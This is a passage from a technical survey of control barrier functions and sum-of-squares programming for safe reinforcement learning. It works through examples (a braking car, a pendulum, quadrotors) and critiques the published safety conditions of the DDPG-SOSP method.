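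A filtered learner can do at least as well as the best always-safe policy, because that policy never proposes an unsafe action and so the filter never changes it. The learner cannot do better than that policy, since everything it does after filtering is also safe. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, filtered learners with a valid filter had no violations and matched or exceeded the baselines' performance.

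The filters in most barrier methods are more restrictive than this. With a gain of 1, the braking car has to start braking immediately, although it could coast for another tenth of a second and still stop with 1.2 m to spare. If a fast approach earns more reward, the filter rules out the best safe behaviour. A discrete-time filter is ideal in the theorem's sense if η = 1 and h describes the largest safe region, since it then permits every action after which the machine can still stay safe. A smaller η or a smaller region can lower the best attainable reward.

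The theorem also covers only the long run, not how quickly a learner gets there. A filtered learner may need many more episodes if most of its proposals lead to the same correction, as they did for the braking car. Because the theorem covers a policy together with its filter, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* recommends deploying the policy with the same filter used in training.

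## Sum-of-squares programming: proving a barrier valid and finding a controller

A safety filter protects a system only if its barrier is valid. One line of algebra proved that the braking car's barrier is valid, but most machines need another method. Checking sample states doesn't prove that the barrier condition holds between them, and a grid with 100 points per dimension has 10,000 points for a two-dimensional state and 10²⁴ for a twelve-dimensional one. Sum-of-squares (SOS) programming can prove the condition for all states if h, f and g are polynomials. It can also search for a barrier and a controller together.

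If the controller is a polynomial too, the left side of the barrier condition is a polynomial in the state, and the proof has to show that it is never negative in the safe region. Nobody knows a fast method for deciding whether an arbitrary polynomial of degree four or more ever becomes negative, and *A Semi-Algebraic Framework for Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions* (Clark, 2022) proves that verifying a barrier is at least as hard. For any polynomial r(x), we can define a system without inputs in which x stays constant and an extra variable y grows at speed 1. If the barrier is h = y·r(x), the margin h changes at the rate r(x). When y is zero, h is zero for every x, so the margin must not be falling at any x. The barrier is therefore valid only if r is never negative, and a fast test for all barriers would also quickly decide whether any given polynomial ever becomes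 negative.

### Writing a polynomial as squares

SOS programming replaces the hard question with an easier one: can the polynomial be written as a sum of squares of other polynomials? If it can, it is never negative. Take x⁴ − x² + 1. Put the monomials 1, x and x² into a vector z and look for a symmetric matrix Q with

x⁴ − x² + 1 = zᵀQz

Several matrices satisfy this equation, because x² arises both as x times x and as 1 times x². They all have the form

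| | 1 | x | x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | c |
| **x** | 0 | −1 − 2c | 0 |
| **x²** | c | 0 | 1 |

with eigenvalues 1 + c, 1 − c and −1 − 2c. The obvious choice, c = 0, has an eigenvalue of −1 and proves nothing. But with c = −1/2 no eigenvalue is negative, and the matrix gives

x⁴ − x² + 1 = (x² − 1/2)² + 3/4

Any symmetric matrix Q without negative eigenvalues factors as Q = LLᵀ, so zᵀQz is the squared length of Lᵀz, which is a sum of squares. Conversely, every sum of squares comes from such a matrix. To test a polynomial, we therefore search for a Q with no negative eigenvalues whose entries reproduce the polynomial's coefficients. This search is a semidefinite program (SDP). It is convex because the average of two matrices that meet these conditions also meets them, so a solver cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

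Some polynomials are never negative and still fail the test. The mathematician Theodore Motzkin published the first explicit example in 1967:

x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1

The polynomial x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1 is never negative, because x²y² is the geometric mean of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1, and a geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average. However, the polynomial is not a sum of squares. If it were, the squared polynomials could contain only the monomials 1, xy, x²y and xy². The coefficient of x²y² would then be the sum of the squared coefficients of xy, which cannot equal −3.

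### A controller gain found by hand

The system ẋ = x + u has one state variable, which runs away from zero if nothing controls it. Let the safe region be −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, with h = 1 − x², and let the controller be u = −kx with an unknown gain k. Then ḣ = −2x(x + u) = 2(k − 1)x², and the barrier condition becomes

(2k − 2 − α)x² + α ≥ 0

With z = (1, x), Q is diagonal with entries α and 2k − 2 − α, so the polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when k ≥ 1 + α/2. For α = 2, the gain k must be at least 2.

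This is stricter than necessary, because it makes the condition hold at x = 5 as well as at x = 0.5. Only states with h ≥ 0 matter. To restrict the test to them, one subtracts s·h, where s is itself an SOS polynomial, called a multiplier. If the left side of the condition minus s·h is a sum of squares, then the left side is at least s·h, which is never negative inside the region. Outside it, h is negative and the left side may be negative too. With a constant multiplier s ≥ 0, the new polynomial is

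(2k − 2 − α + s)x² + α − s

Setting s = α leaves 2(k − 1)x², so k ≥ 1 is enough for any α. A smaller gain fails because the state at x = 1 then moves outwards at speed 1 − k.

Both k and s appear linearly, so a solver can look for them together, proving the barrier valid and choosing the controller in the same computation. If the engineer asks for the smallest gain, the program returns k = 1.

The example also shows why a failed search does not mean the barrier is invalid. For α = 2 and k = 1.5, the condition without a multiplier is 2 − x² ≥ 0, which fails for large x, so the solver finds no proof. The controller is still safe, and using any constant multiplier between 1 and 2 proves it.

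### Proofs that no bad state exists

Multipliers come from a theorem of real algebraic geometry called the Positivstellensatz. It says that if a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has no solution, then some algebraic identity makes the contradiction visible. For example, no number x satisfies both 1 − x² ≥ 0 and x − 2 ≥ 0, and this identity proves it:

(x − 1)² + 1 + (1 − x²) + 2(x − 2) + 1 = 0

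Multiplying out confirms that the equation is true for every x. If some x satisfied both inequalities, no term on the left would be negative and the sum would be at least 2, so it could not be zero.

To prove a barrier valid, one applies the theorem to the states that would break it. If the action has no limits, a state breaks the barrier only if three things hold there: h is zero, the action has no effect on h, and the drift makes h fall. In symbols, h = 0, ∇h·g = 0 and ∇h·f < 0. In the scalar example, ∇h·f = −2x² and ∇h·g = −2x, and a suitable identity is

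(x + 2x³)(−2x) + 2x² + (−2x²)² = 0

At a bad state the first term would be zero and the other two positive, so no bad state exists. The identity also gives a controller. Clark proved that if the multiplier of −∇h·f is positive everywhere, dividing the factor in front of ∇h·g by that multiplier and reversing the sign produces a smooth, safe controller. Here the multiplier is 1 and the controller is u = −x − 2x³, which turns the system into ẋ = −2x³.

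The theorem guarantees that an identity exists for every valid barrier, but the identity may need polynomials of very high degree, and a solver needs a degree limit in advance. Clark notes that if the solver finds no identity within that limit, the barrier may still be valid.

A less general method looks for a polynomial controller that makes the left side of the barrier condition a sum of squares, as in the scalar example. It can fail at every degree. In Clark's counterexample, a variable y grows at speed 1, the other variables x stay constant, and h = y·p(x), where p is a polynomial like Motzkin's that is never negative but is not a sum of squares. The margin never falls, so the system never leaves the region. The system has no input, so no controller can change the left side of the condition, which equals p when y = 0. If the left side were a sum of squares, it would still be one after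 setting y to zero, but p is not a sum of squares.

Anyone can check an identity without trusting the solver, and checking is worthwhile. One of Clark's worked examples uses the dynamics ẋ₁ = −x₁³ + u and ẋ₂ = x₁ + 4x₂², with the barrier h = x₁² − x₂³ + β and β > 0. He offers an identity as proof that an unlimited action can keep the system in the region. For β = 1, however, at the boundary state (0, 1) the action has no effect on h, which is falling at a rate of 12, so the barrier is invalid. The squared term in the published identity has the opposite sign from the one in the theorem.

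### Limits on the action

In the scalar example, suppose the motor can deliver only |u| ≤ 0.8. At x = 1 the barrier condition requires u ≤ −1, while the motor limit requires −u ≤ 0.8. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.2, which is false, so no action satisfies both. By Farkas's lemma, whenever linear inequalities in u have no common solution, adding them with suitable nonnegative weights cancels u and leaves a false statement.

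Clark uses this to remove the action from the problem. A state x is then bad if weights y with this property exist, and the barrier is valid if no such pair (x, y) exists. The Positivstellensatz applies to pairs as well as to states. The test doesn't involve a controller, so a safe controller need not be a polynomial, but it needs one extra variable for the barrier condition and one for each limit on the action. An earlier conference paper, *Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions* (2021), gave the conditions for single and high-order barriers but not for limited actions.

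The framework covers any region that polynomial equations and inequalities can describe, including regions with corners. Corners need separate checks, because several barrier conditions apply there at once. Clark gives the example of the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1 for the system

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + u  and  ẋ₂ = x₁ + 4x₂

At the corner (0, 1), one edge requires u ≤ −4 and the other u ≥ 4. No action satisfies both, so no controller can keep the system in the diamond.

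With M barriers, the method must check every combination that can be active at once, and there can be up to 2ᴹ. High-order barriers need only one check, because the action affects only the last function in their staged construction and the earlier conditions hold automatically inside the region.

### Searching for the barrier too

So far the barrier h was given. If the program must also choose h, the conditions contain products of unknowns, such as the multiplier times h or the gradient of h times the controller, and these products make the problem nonconvex.

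The scalar example shows what happens. With |u| ≤ 0.8, the region |x| ≤ 1 is too large, so let h = c − x² and look for the largest c. The gain has to be at least 1, as before, and k = 1 uses the least force. To keep the action within its limits, both 0.8 − x and 0.8 + x must be non-negative in the region. With a constant multiplier t, the program requires

0.8 ± x − t(c − x²)

to be sums of squares, which is the case when t is positive and t(0.8 − tc) ≥ 1/4. The pairs (t, c) = (0.625, 0.64) and (2.8, 0.25) both satisfy this inequality, but the point halfway between them does not, so the set of solutions is not convex.

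The usual way out is to fix some of the unknowns, solve for the rest, and then swap. Start with c = 0.25, the region |x| ≤ 0.5. With c fixed, choose the t that satisfies the inequality with the most room to spare, which is 0.4/c. Then fix t and find the largest c. Repeating the two steps gives

| Round | c | Region |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | \|x\| ≤ 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | \|x\| ≤ 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.55 | \|x\| ≤ 0.74 |
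| 3 | 0.63 | \|x\| ≤ 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.64 | \|x\| ≤ 0.80 |

The limit is the true answer, because the motor cannot cancel the drift beyond |x| = 0.8. Each round starts from a valid solution, so c cannot decrease, but it can fail to increase. With c = 0.25, for example, t ≈ 0.35 also barely satisfies the inequality. If the solver returns this value, the largest c for that t is still 0.25, and the search stops in the first round at a region far smaller than the best one. The outcome of an alternating search therefore depends on the starting point and on which of the many valid multipliers the solver returns.

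The search also needs a valid barrier to start from, which often comes from linearising the system near a resting point. Standard methods then give a stabilising controller and a small ellipsoid around the point that the controller keeps invariant. Clark proposes both an alternating search and a barrier built from such a linearisation. The journal version of this work, *A Semialgebraic Framework for Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions* (2025), has case studies on a quadrotor and a power converter.

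### Barriers that do not conflict with the goal

The usual filter gives up progress towards the goal when the barrier constraint conflicts with a goal constraint. Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Synthesis of Compatible Control Lyapunov and Control Barrier Functions*, search for a barrier h and a Lyapunov function V together so that this conflict cannot arise. V measures distance from the goal, and the pair is compatible if every state with h ≥ 0 and V ≤ 1 has an allowed action that satisfies both constraints. From any such state, a controller that enforces both constraints reaches the goal without leaving the safe region.

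The proof again uses Farkas's lemma to remove the action. Dai and colleagues write each weight as a square to keep it nonnegative, and use multipliers to restrict the test to states with h ≥ 0 and V ≤ 1. Separate conditions ensure that h < 0 at every unsafe state. The search alternates between two steps. The solver first finds multipliers with h and V fixed, then looks for a new h and V with most of these multipliers fixed. The second step is convex only because α is linear, which makes the conditions linear in h and V.

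The size of the region is hard to maximise directly, so the program uses a chosen list of states that the region should include. It minimises the total amount by which h and V miss their limits at these states. A barrier multiplied by a positive number is still a barrier, so without further restrictions the program could reduce this total just by scaling h up. To prevent this, the program also keeps the value of h at the goal between two bounds.

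Their small test system has an angle θ and a second variable γ:

θ̇ = u  and  γ̇ = −sin θ − u,  with |u| ≤ 1

The search began with a small region around the goal and enlarged it until it almost touched both the unsafe states and the states where the two conditions conflict. A method that computed h and V separately found functions that were each valid, but its region included states where no action satisfied both conditions. A filter would have failed in those states.

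The larger test was a quadrotor with 13 state variables and the ground as its obstacle. Dai and colleagues simulated flights from several starting points with a controller that used as little thrust as the constraints allowed. The quadrotor sank at first, levelled out above the ground and rose to its goal. The SOS proof is stronger evidence than these flights because it covers every starting point in the region. However, both h and V were quadratic, so the region is the overlap of two simple shapes. Dai and colleagues expect a complicated safe region to need a polynomial of very high degree, and suggest combining several simple barriers instead.

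### Finding a state that breaks the barrier

When an SOS search fails, the engineer does not learn whether the barrier is invalid, or where it fails. *Verification and Synthesis of Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) turns verification into a minimisation. For each boundary state, the method takes the highest ḣ that an allowed action can guarantee against the worst disturbance, then searches for the state where this value is lowest. The barrier is valid if the minimum is zero or more; otherwise, the minimising state is a counterexample.

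This minimisation is not convex either, but a sequence of ever larger SDPs, known as Lasserre's hierarchy, gives lower bounds that approach the true minimum. A single non-negative bound is enough to prove the barrier valid. In some cases the bound equals the minimum, and the SDP's solution then gives the minimising state.

They tested this on a Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system, with an input limited to |u| ≤ 5:

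ẋ₁ = x₂  and  ẋ₂ = ½(1 − x₂²)x₂ − x₁ + x₁u

For the circular barrier h = θ − x₁² − x₂², where θ is the squared radius, h changes at the rate −x₂²(1 − x₂²) − 2x₁x₂u. Where x₁ = 0, the input has no effect on this rate. If the circle's radius is below 1, the oscillator gains energy at the boundary points where x₁ = 0 and leaves the circle. For θ = 0.1, the program returned the two states (0, ±0.316), where h falls at a rate of 0.09. All the circles were valid from θ = 1 to θ = 2, the largest value tested. Small safe regions are therefore not always easier to stay inside than large ones. Kang and colleagues report that the SOS test in Clark's framework simply finds no solution for the invalid circles.

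The best action in this example is +5 or −5, depending on the signs of x₁ and x₂, so it jumps between the limits. A method that requires a polynomial controller cannot reproduce these jumps and may reject valid barriers.

To choose a barrier, Kang and colleagues compute a polynomial lower bound on the true minimum, as a function of the barrier's parameters, and then maximise it. For the oscillator with a disturbance of up to 0.1, they found elliptical barriers for which some action always makes h rise on the boundary, at a rate of at least 1.06 in the best case. The method does not depend on a starting point, and its bounds converge to the best barrier in the chosen family as the SDPs grow. But it cannot show that a family contains no valid barrier, and the size of the SDPs restricts it to systems with few state variables.

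The solver's lower bounds can also be slightly wrong. For the circular barriers without a disturbance, the minimum cannot exceed zero, because h does not change where x₂ = 0, yet one reported lower bound was +0.0000088. Even an error this small could make a slightly invalid barrier appear valid, so a barrier with a clearly positive minimum, like the ellipses, is safer to rely on.

### Enlarging a backup set

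An engineer can build a safety filter from a small backup set and a simple backup controller that keeps the system in it, instead of finding one barrier for the whole safe region. The filter treats a state as safe if the backup controller would bring the system to the backup set within a fixed time without violating a safety constraint on the way. A small set or a poor controller makes the filter too cautious. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (Chun, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) uses SOS programming to compute a larger backup set and a controller for it.

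They look for a polynomial V(t, x), a polynomial controller and a level γ. At each time t, the states with V(t, x) ≤ γ form a set, and the SOS conditions ensure that

- V does not rise along the motion under the new controller, so the state remains in the moving set;
- at the final time, this set lies inside the old backup set;
- at time zero it contains the old backup set, lies inside the permitted states, and includes the sets for all later times;
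- the controller respects the limits on the action.

The new controller therefore brings the system from any state in the set for time zero into the old backup set while keeping it inside the larger set, and the old controller takes over from there. So the set for time zero is also a valid backup set.

The conditions contain products of V with the controller and with some of the multipliers, so the algorithm alternates between two steps. It first fixes V and finds a controller, multipliers and the largest γ. It then fixes these and finds a new V whose set contains the previous one. Many functions V are suitable, and the algorithm picks one well inside the constraints to leave room for the next step. The method guarantees only a local optimum.

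One test system was a point that moves along a line with an acceleration between −1 and 1 and must not cross a boundary. This is the braking car with a = 1, except that it can also accelerate and reverse. The backup controller brakes fully. If d is the distance to the boundary and v is the speed towards it, the filter accepts states with d ≥ (v + 1)²/2 when it uses the original backup set and a horizon of 2 s. At v = 1 this requires a distance of 2, although the true stopping distance is 0.5. The plots show a noticeably larger accepted region with the new set, and the filter intervened later, but Chun and colleagues do not quantify the gain.

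Lengthening the horizon from 2 s to 4 s would also have helped in this test, because the original filter would then accept every safe state with a speed of up to 1.5 towards the boundary. But it would have to simulate the backup controller twice as far ahead at every control step, whereas the SOS program runs once, before the machine operates.

The other test was a quadrotor's sideways motion, with position, velocity, roll angle and roll rate as the state. The certified region again grew noticeably, and the filter let a policy that tilted the quadrotor steadily to one side run slightly longer before intervening. Both tests were simulations with few state variables. A learner with such a filter could explore more of the safe region, though Chun and colleagues did not test one.

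### Growth with the number of variables

To test a polynomial of degree up to 2d in n variables, the vector z needs all monomials of degree up to d. Their number is the binomial coefficient C(n + d, d), and Q has one row and one column for each:

| Variables n | Rows of Q for d = 2 | Rows of Q for d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 15 | 35 |
| 10 | 66 | 286 |
| 13 | 105 | 560 |
| 30 | 496 | 5,456 |

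With two variables and d = 2, Q is a 6 by 6 matrix with 21 distinct entries. With ten variables and d = 3, it is 286 by 286 and has 41,041 distinct entries. For a fixed degree, Q grows far more slowly with the number of variables than a grid does, but solvers handle matrices with thousands of rows badly.

The weights from Farkas's lemma count as variables too. After replacing the angle with its sine and cosine, Dai and colleagues have three state variables and four weights in their small system, or seven variables in total. A quadrotor with 13 state variables and an upper and a lower limit on each of four rotors would have ten weights, or 23 variables in total. That would give 2,600 monomials up to degree 3, although a solver can leave out those that cannot occur. In their tests, finding the multipliers took 0.05 s for the small system and 213 s for the quadrotor, and finding a new h and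 V took 0.08 s and 149 s. Each round therefore takes about six minutes for the quadrotor, which is practical before training but too slow for a control loop.

Engineers reduce the size of the problem in several ways, each of which can miss a proof that the full method would find. The Positivstellensatz allows a multiplier for every product of the constraints, so ten inequalities would need 1,024 multipliers. The S-procedure keeps only one for each inequality plus one free term, for a total of 11. Dai and colleagues use the S-procedure with multipliers of degree four or less. Their region for the small system almost touches the system's limits, so the simplification lost little there.

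Another simplification is to require a scaled diagonally dominant sum of squares (SDSOS), in which each squared polynomial has at most two monomials. This replaces the search for a Q without negative eigenvalues with a second-order cone program, which takes much less computation than an SDP of the same size. But the SDSOS condition is stricter and rejects some sums of squares, such as (x + y + z)². Dai and colleagues applied it to some of the multipliers for the quadrotor to improve the solver's numerical behaviour. Chun and colleagues plan to use it next for systems with more state variables.

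### Systems that are not polynomial

The pendulum's equations contain sin θ, which is not a polynomial. An exact remedy makes s = sin θ and c = cos θ state variables in place of the angle. With ω for the angular velocity, they obey

ṡ = cω  and  ċ = −sω,  with s² + c² = 1

and all of these expressions are polynomials. The limit of 1 radian on either side becomes c ≥ 0.54. Both Clark and Dai and colleagues use this substitution. It costs one extra variable per angle, and it works only if the angle appears nowhere outside sines, cosines and related functions.

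Otherwise the engineer has to approximate. Chun and colleagues replace sin x with x − 0.166x³ for the quadrotor's roll angle. Within their limit of 15 degrees, the error is negligible, at less than 0.000003. At 1 radian, the pendulum's limit, it is 0.0075. In either case, the proof holds for the polynomial system and not for the original one. To cover the original, the engineer can bound the approximation error and treat it as a disturbance, as in the barriers of Kang and colleagues, but this makes the safe region smaller.

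## DDPG-SOSP: a sum-of-squares program inside the learning loop

The quadratic program in RL-CBF handles only safe regions with flat sides, and it checks the barrier condition only at the current state. Sum-of-squares programming can handle curved regions and prove conditions for every state in them. In *Barrier Certified Safety Learning Control*, Huang, Li and Han (2022) therefore kept RL-CBF's three-part controller, with DDPG as the learning algorithm, and replaced the QP with an SOS program. They report better results than with a QP in a pendulum simulation and claim that the program also tunes the learner's hyperparameters. The idea is good, but the conditions as printed do not support the safety theorem.

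### A polynomial model of the pendulum

An SOS program needs polynomial dynamics, and the pendulum's equations contain a sine. Treating the sine and cosine of the angle as state variables removes it exactly only in continuous time. When the pendulum moves in steps of 0.05 s, the next sine is

sin θ(next) = sin θ cos(0.05 ω(next)) + cos θ sin(0.05 ω(next))

and now the velocity is inside a sine and a cosine.

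Huang, Li and Han use Chebyshev interpolation instead. It picks the polynomial that agrees with the sine at a few chosen points, which lie closer together towards the ends of the interval so that the error stays small everywhere in it. With four points between −1 and 1 radian, the result is

sin θ ≈ 0.9990θ − 0.1585θ³

Its largest error on the interval is about 0.001, compared with 0.008 for the Taylor polynomial θ − θ³/6. An error of 0.001 in the sine causes an error of only 0.00004 rad in the pendulum's next angle. Outside the interval, the approximation soon becomes useless. At 3 rad it gives −1.28, but the true sine is 0.14.

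The unknown part of the dynamics, d(x), also has to be expressed as a polynomial. As in RL-CBF, a Gaussian process estimates it from data, but with the usual bell-shaped kernel the estimate is a sum of exponentials. Huang, Li and Han therefore use a Gaussian process whose mean is a polynomial. Huang and Han had introduced it a year earlier in *On Estimating the Probabilistic Region of Attraction for Partially Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2021), where they combined it with Chebyshev interpolation to estimate, with probability bounds, the region from which a system returns to rest.

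A polynomial kernel, such as (1 + x·x′)², gives a GP whose mean is a polynomial of degree two and whose variance σ² is a polynomial of degree four. But this GP models d itself as a polynomial of degree two. With enough data its variance becomes small everywhere, even where the true d has a different shape and the mean may be wrong.

### The conditions and the algorithm

Let F(x) be the polynomial drift, including the GP mean, so that the model predicts F(x) + g(x)u as the next state. Let Δh be the predicted change in the margin over one step, h(x_{t+1}) − h(x_t). Polynomials μ₁, μ₂ and so on describe the unsafe regions. The program looks for a small correcting action and for SOS multipliers L and M_i such that

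- Δh − L·h is a sum of squares;
- −Δh − M_i·μ_i is a sum of squares for every unsafe region i.

The program's solution, the action u_SOS, replaces the QP's correction in the three-part controller. Otherwise, an episode runs as in RL-CBF. The controller applies the sum of the three parts to the pendulum, DDPG learns from the recorded transitions, and the algorithm refits the correction network and the GP.

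A proof over a whole region needs a correction that varies with the state. Take the scalar system ẋ = x + u again, now in steps of 0.1 s, so that

x(next) = 1.1x + 0.1u

with h = 1 − x². At x = 1 the action must be −1 or less, and at x = −1 it must be 1 or more. No single number satisfies both, so the unknown in the program has to be a polynomial u_SOS(x).

The proof must also cover the action the machine carries out, which includes the outputs of two neural networks. These outputs are not polynomials in the state, but an implementation can insert their current values as constants, solve the program, and apply the correction for the current state. The next step is then safe if the program's conditions are right, although the solver does a lot of unnecessary work on states the machine is not in. Leaving the networks out would be a mistake, because with u_SOS = −x alone the scalar system stays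 where it is, but any outward push from the policy at x = 1 takes it out of the region.

### A margin that may never shrink

In the safe region, h and L are both nonnegative, so the first condition implies Δh ≥ 0. This keeps the system in the region, but it is the strictest discrete barrier condition (η = 0), and the standard definition excludes it. For example, in *Synthesis of Discrete-time Control Barrier Functions for Polynomial Systems*, Shakhesi, Heemels and Katriniok (2025) allow only conditions that let h decrease by some amount everywhere inside the region.

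Early barrier certificates had the same defect in continuous time. For the pendulum with h = 1 − θ², the condition Δh ≥ 0 means the angle may never grow. Suppose the pendulum is at 0.2 rad and moving outwards at 3 rad/s. Stopping the angle from growing in the next step would take a torque of −21, but the motor can only deliver −15. The pendulum is still safe, because full braking would stop it at about 0.245 rad, far inside the limit of 1.

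The condition is most restrictive where h is largest. Any move from that point lowers h, so the controller must stay there. In the scalar example, the only permitted action at x = 0 is u = 0, although every action between −10 and 10 would keep the next state in the safe region. This is acceptable for balancing a pendulum, where the goal is to stay at the centre, but it prevents a robot from crossing its safe region to reach a goal.

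### What the second condition does

The second condition should presumably keep the safe region and the unsafe regions apart. It doesn't mention h on its own, however, only its change. Adding it to the first condition cancels Δh, and with it the action. Since a sum of two SOS polynomials is again SOS,

−(L·h + M_i·μ_i)

must be a sum of squares, and so L·h + M_i·μ_i ≤ 0 at every state. What follows depends on the sign of μ_i.

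Suppose first that μ_i is positive at the permitted states and negative in the unsafe region. Inside the safe region, h and μ_i are then both positive, and neither multiplier can be negative. Two nonnegative terms that add up to zero or less must both be zero, so L and M_i are zero throughout the interior of the safe region. They are therefore zero everywhere, because a polynomial that is zero on an open region is zero everywhere. Both Δh and −Δh must then be sums of squares, so Δh must be zero at every state, which no useful controller can achieve. In the scalar example, the state would have to stay where it is or jump back and forth between x and −x.

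Now suppose that μ_i is positive in the unsafe region, which seems more likely to be what Huang, Li and Han meant. Then the sum of the conditions does help, because L·h and M_i·μ_i would both have to be zero at any state that was both safe and unsafe. If the multipliers are positive there, the two regions can overlap only where their boundaries touch. But the condition also requires Δh ≤ 0 in the unsafe region, which would prevent a system that has entered it from recovering.

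The scalar example shows how bad this is. Let the unsafe region be |x| ≥ 2, with μ = x² − 4. The controller u = −3x gives x(next) = 0.8x and brings every state back to zero, but the second condition rejects it. The controller u = x³ − 3x, on the other hand, passes both conditions, with

L = 0.2x² + 0.02x⁴  and  M = 0.1x²

It gives x(next) = 0.8x + 0.1x³. From x = 1 the state moves to 0.9 and then on towards zero, as it should. From x = 2 it moves to 2.4, then to 3.3, and keeps growing. So this controller satisfies the conditions even though it drives an unsafe state further from safety, while a simpler controller that would bring the state back fails them. For the pendulum, the unsafe states also lie outside the interval on which the Chebyshev polynomial is accurate.

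The usual condition, which does not include Δh, requires −h − ε − M_i·μ_i to be a sum of squares, where μ_i is positive in the unsafe region and ε > 0 is small. This makes h negative at every unsafe state but does not prevent the controller from returning to safety.

### Products of the unknown action

SOS solvers need the unknowns to appear linearly, which they do in continuous time if h is fixed. In discrete time a quadratic h squares the next state, and with it the action. For the scalar system with u = −kx, this gives

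Δh = (1 − (1.1 − 0.1k)²)x²

which is quadratic in the gain k.

When the safe region is an ellipsoid, a Schur complement solves the problem. Let h = 1 − xᵀPx, where all eigenvalues of P are positive, and let v = F(x) + g(x)u be the predicted next state. The barrier condition then has the form vᵀPv ≤ r(x), where r contains only the current margin and the multiplier. This inequality holds exactly when the block matrix

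| | |
|---|---|
| r | vᵀ |
| v | P⁻¹ |

has no negative eigenvalues. The action enters this matrix linearly through v, so the search is convex again. For the scalar example, with Δh ≥ 0 and c = 1.1 − 0.1k, the matrix has rows (1, c) and (c, 1) and eigenvalues 1 + c and 1 − c. Both are nonnegative for every k from 1 to 21.

The trick needs a convex safe region. If the system has to stay outside a disc, the permitted next states surround a hole, and an action halfway between two permitted ones can be forbidden. The trick also doesn't help with the second condition of DDPG-SOSP, where the sign of Δh is reversed. With a quadratic h for an ellipsoid, the first condition requires the next state to be in a convex set, so reversing the sign means the next state must be outside one.

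The problem is harder if the program must also find the barrier. Shakhesi and colleagues show by example that the alternating searches used in continuous time fail for discrete-time barriers, because fixing some of the unknowns no longer makes the problem linear in the rest. According to them, earlier SOS methods avoided this either by using only barriers that are linear in the state or by allowing every action above a polynomial bound, which fails if the machine needs a negative action somewhere. Their method finds quadratic barriers together with polynomial policies under limits on the action, and they extend it to barriers of higher degree. In 2025 they still described finding curved invariant sets for discrete-time polynomial systems as an open problem for SOS programming.

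The problem is easier for linear systems. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (Fochesato, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses block-matrix conditions like the one above to find an ellipsoid and a linear controller in one convex program. It also covers bounded disturbances and the probability that a whole run stays safe.

DDPG-SOSP solves its program in two steps, and the second minimises a scalar objective that does not include the action. Unless a constraint ties this scalar to the size of the action, all permitted actions are equally good. In the scalar example, k = 1 is the smallest correction, but a solver that keeps well inside the permitted range would return a gain near 11, which would send the state to zero in one step and override the policy's action. To fix this, one can add a variable τ, require ‖u‖² ≤ τ through another Schur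 complement, and minimise τ.

### Model error and the probability in the theorem

Huang, Li and Han's theorem, like the one for RL-CBF, gives a probability of staying safe. But RL-CBF subtracts k_δ standard deviations from the predicted h, while the SOS program uses only the GP mean. If the prediction error is as likely to be positive as negative and the action only just meets the condition, the true margin is smaller than the predicted one at about half of all steps.

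A single small error will not usually cause an accident, since the current margin absorbs it, but repeated errors are more dangerous. Suppose the true margin always ends up 0.002 below the prediction and the controller only just meets its condition. With η = 0, the strictest condition on paper, the margin falls by 0.002 at each step. Starting from 0.1, it reaches zero after 50 steps and −0.3 after 200, and the condition does not limit how far it can fall. With η = 0.1, the margin would shrink faster at first and reach zero after about 17 steps, but it would never fall below −0.02.

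Adding a margin for the variance would not be enough, because no controller can satisfy Δh ≥ 0 under a disturbance. Where h is largest, even a small unexpected push lowers it. Suppose the scalar system has an unknown error e of at most 0.05 per step. At x = 0 the controller cannot prevent x(next) = 0.05, which lowers h from 1 to 0.9975. The barrier condition can be met if it allows h to decrease slightly. With η = 0.01, the controller u = −3x meets it for every x between −1 and 1 and every permitted error.

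Two other methods account for model uncertainty when designing the controller. *Bayesian Safe Learning and Control with Sum-of-Squares Analysis and Polynomial Kernels* uses the polynomial kernel to compute a stabilising policy with SOS programming, and proves that this policy also stabilises the true dynamics with high confidence. Its SOS program runs between rounds of data collection, when the model has changed. In *Data-Driven Safe Control of Discrete-Time Non-Linear Systems*, Zheng, Miller and Sznaier (2024) look for safe control of every system that could have produced the recorded data, rather than relying on a single estimate. Their first program proves that a suitable policy exists, but this policy is acausal, meaning it may use information a real controller would not yet have when it acts.

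### Conditions that would support the theorem

The parts of a sound version are all available. Let u(x) be a polynomial controller, and let e stand for the prediction error, with one entry e_j for each state variable. For a given h, one would look for u and SOS multipliers L, N_j, M_i, K₁ and K₂ such that the following are sums of squares:

- h(F + gu + e) − (1 − η + L)h − Σ_j N_j(β²σ_j² − e_j²), as a polynomial in x and e;
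- −h − ε − M_i·μ_i for every unsafe region, with μ_i positive there;
- u_max − u − K₁h and u − u_min − K₂h, for a machine with one motor.

The first line requires the barrier condition to hold with a positive η for every error of up to β standard deviations. A polynomial kernel is convenient here because only the variance appears, and the kernel makes it a polynomial too. For the pendulum, the polynomial in the first line has four variables, two for the state and two for the errors. The other lines keep h negative in the unsafe regions and the controller within the motor's limits. If h describes an ellipsoid, a Schur complement makes the first line convex.

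If the true error stays within β standard deviations over the whole region with probability 1 − δ, a solution would prove that u(x) keeps the system safe with the same probability. The choice of β and errors in the motor's strength raise the same difficulties as in RL-CBF.

At each step, a filter could choose the action closest to DDPG's proposal that meets the same barrier condition, so the DDPG policy would not have to be a polynomial. u(x) would guarantee that such an action exists. The filter could also use a larger η than the proof, which would give the learner more freedom. The SOS program would have to run only once per episode, after the GP has new data, because its solution covers every state in the region.

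With these repairs, the SOS program would let RL-CBF use safe regions with curved boundaries. A pendulum's safe region could be an ellipse in angle and velocity, which permits less speed the further the pendulum leans, and the braking car's region could have its true boundary. The program could also handle several unsafe regions by adding one condition on the same barrier for each. The engineer would also learn, before the machine moves, whether the motor is strong enough everywhere in the region.

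### SOS programming in policy iteration

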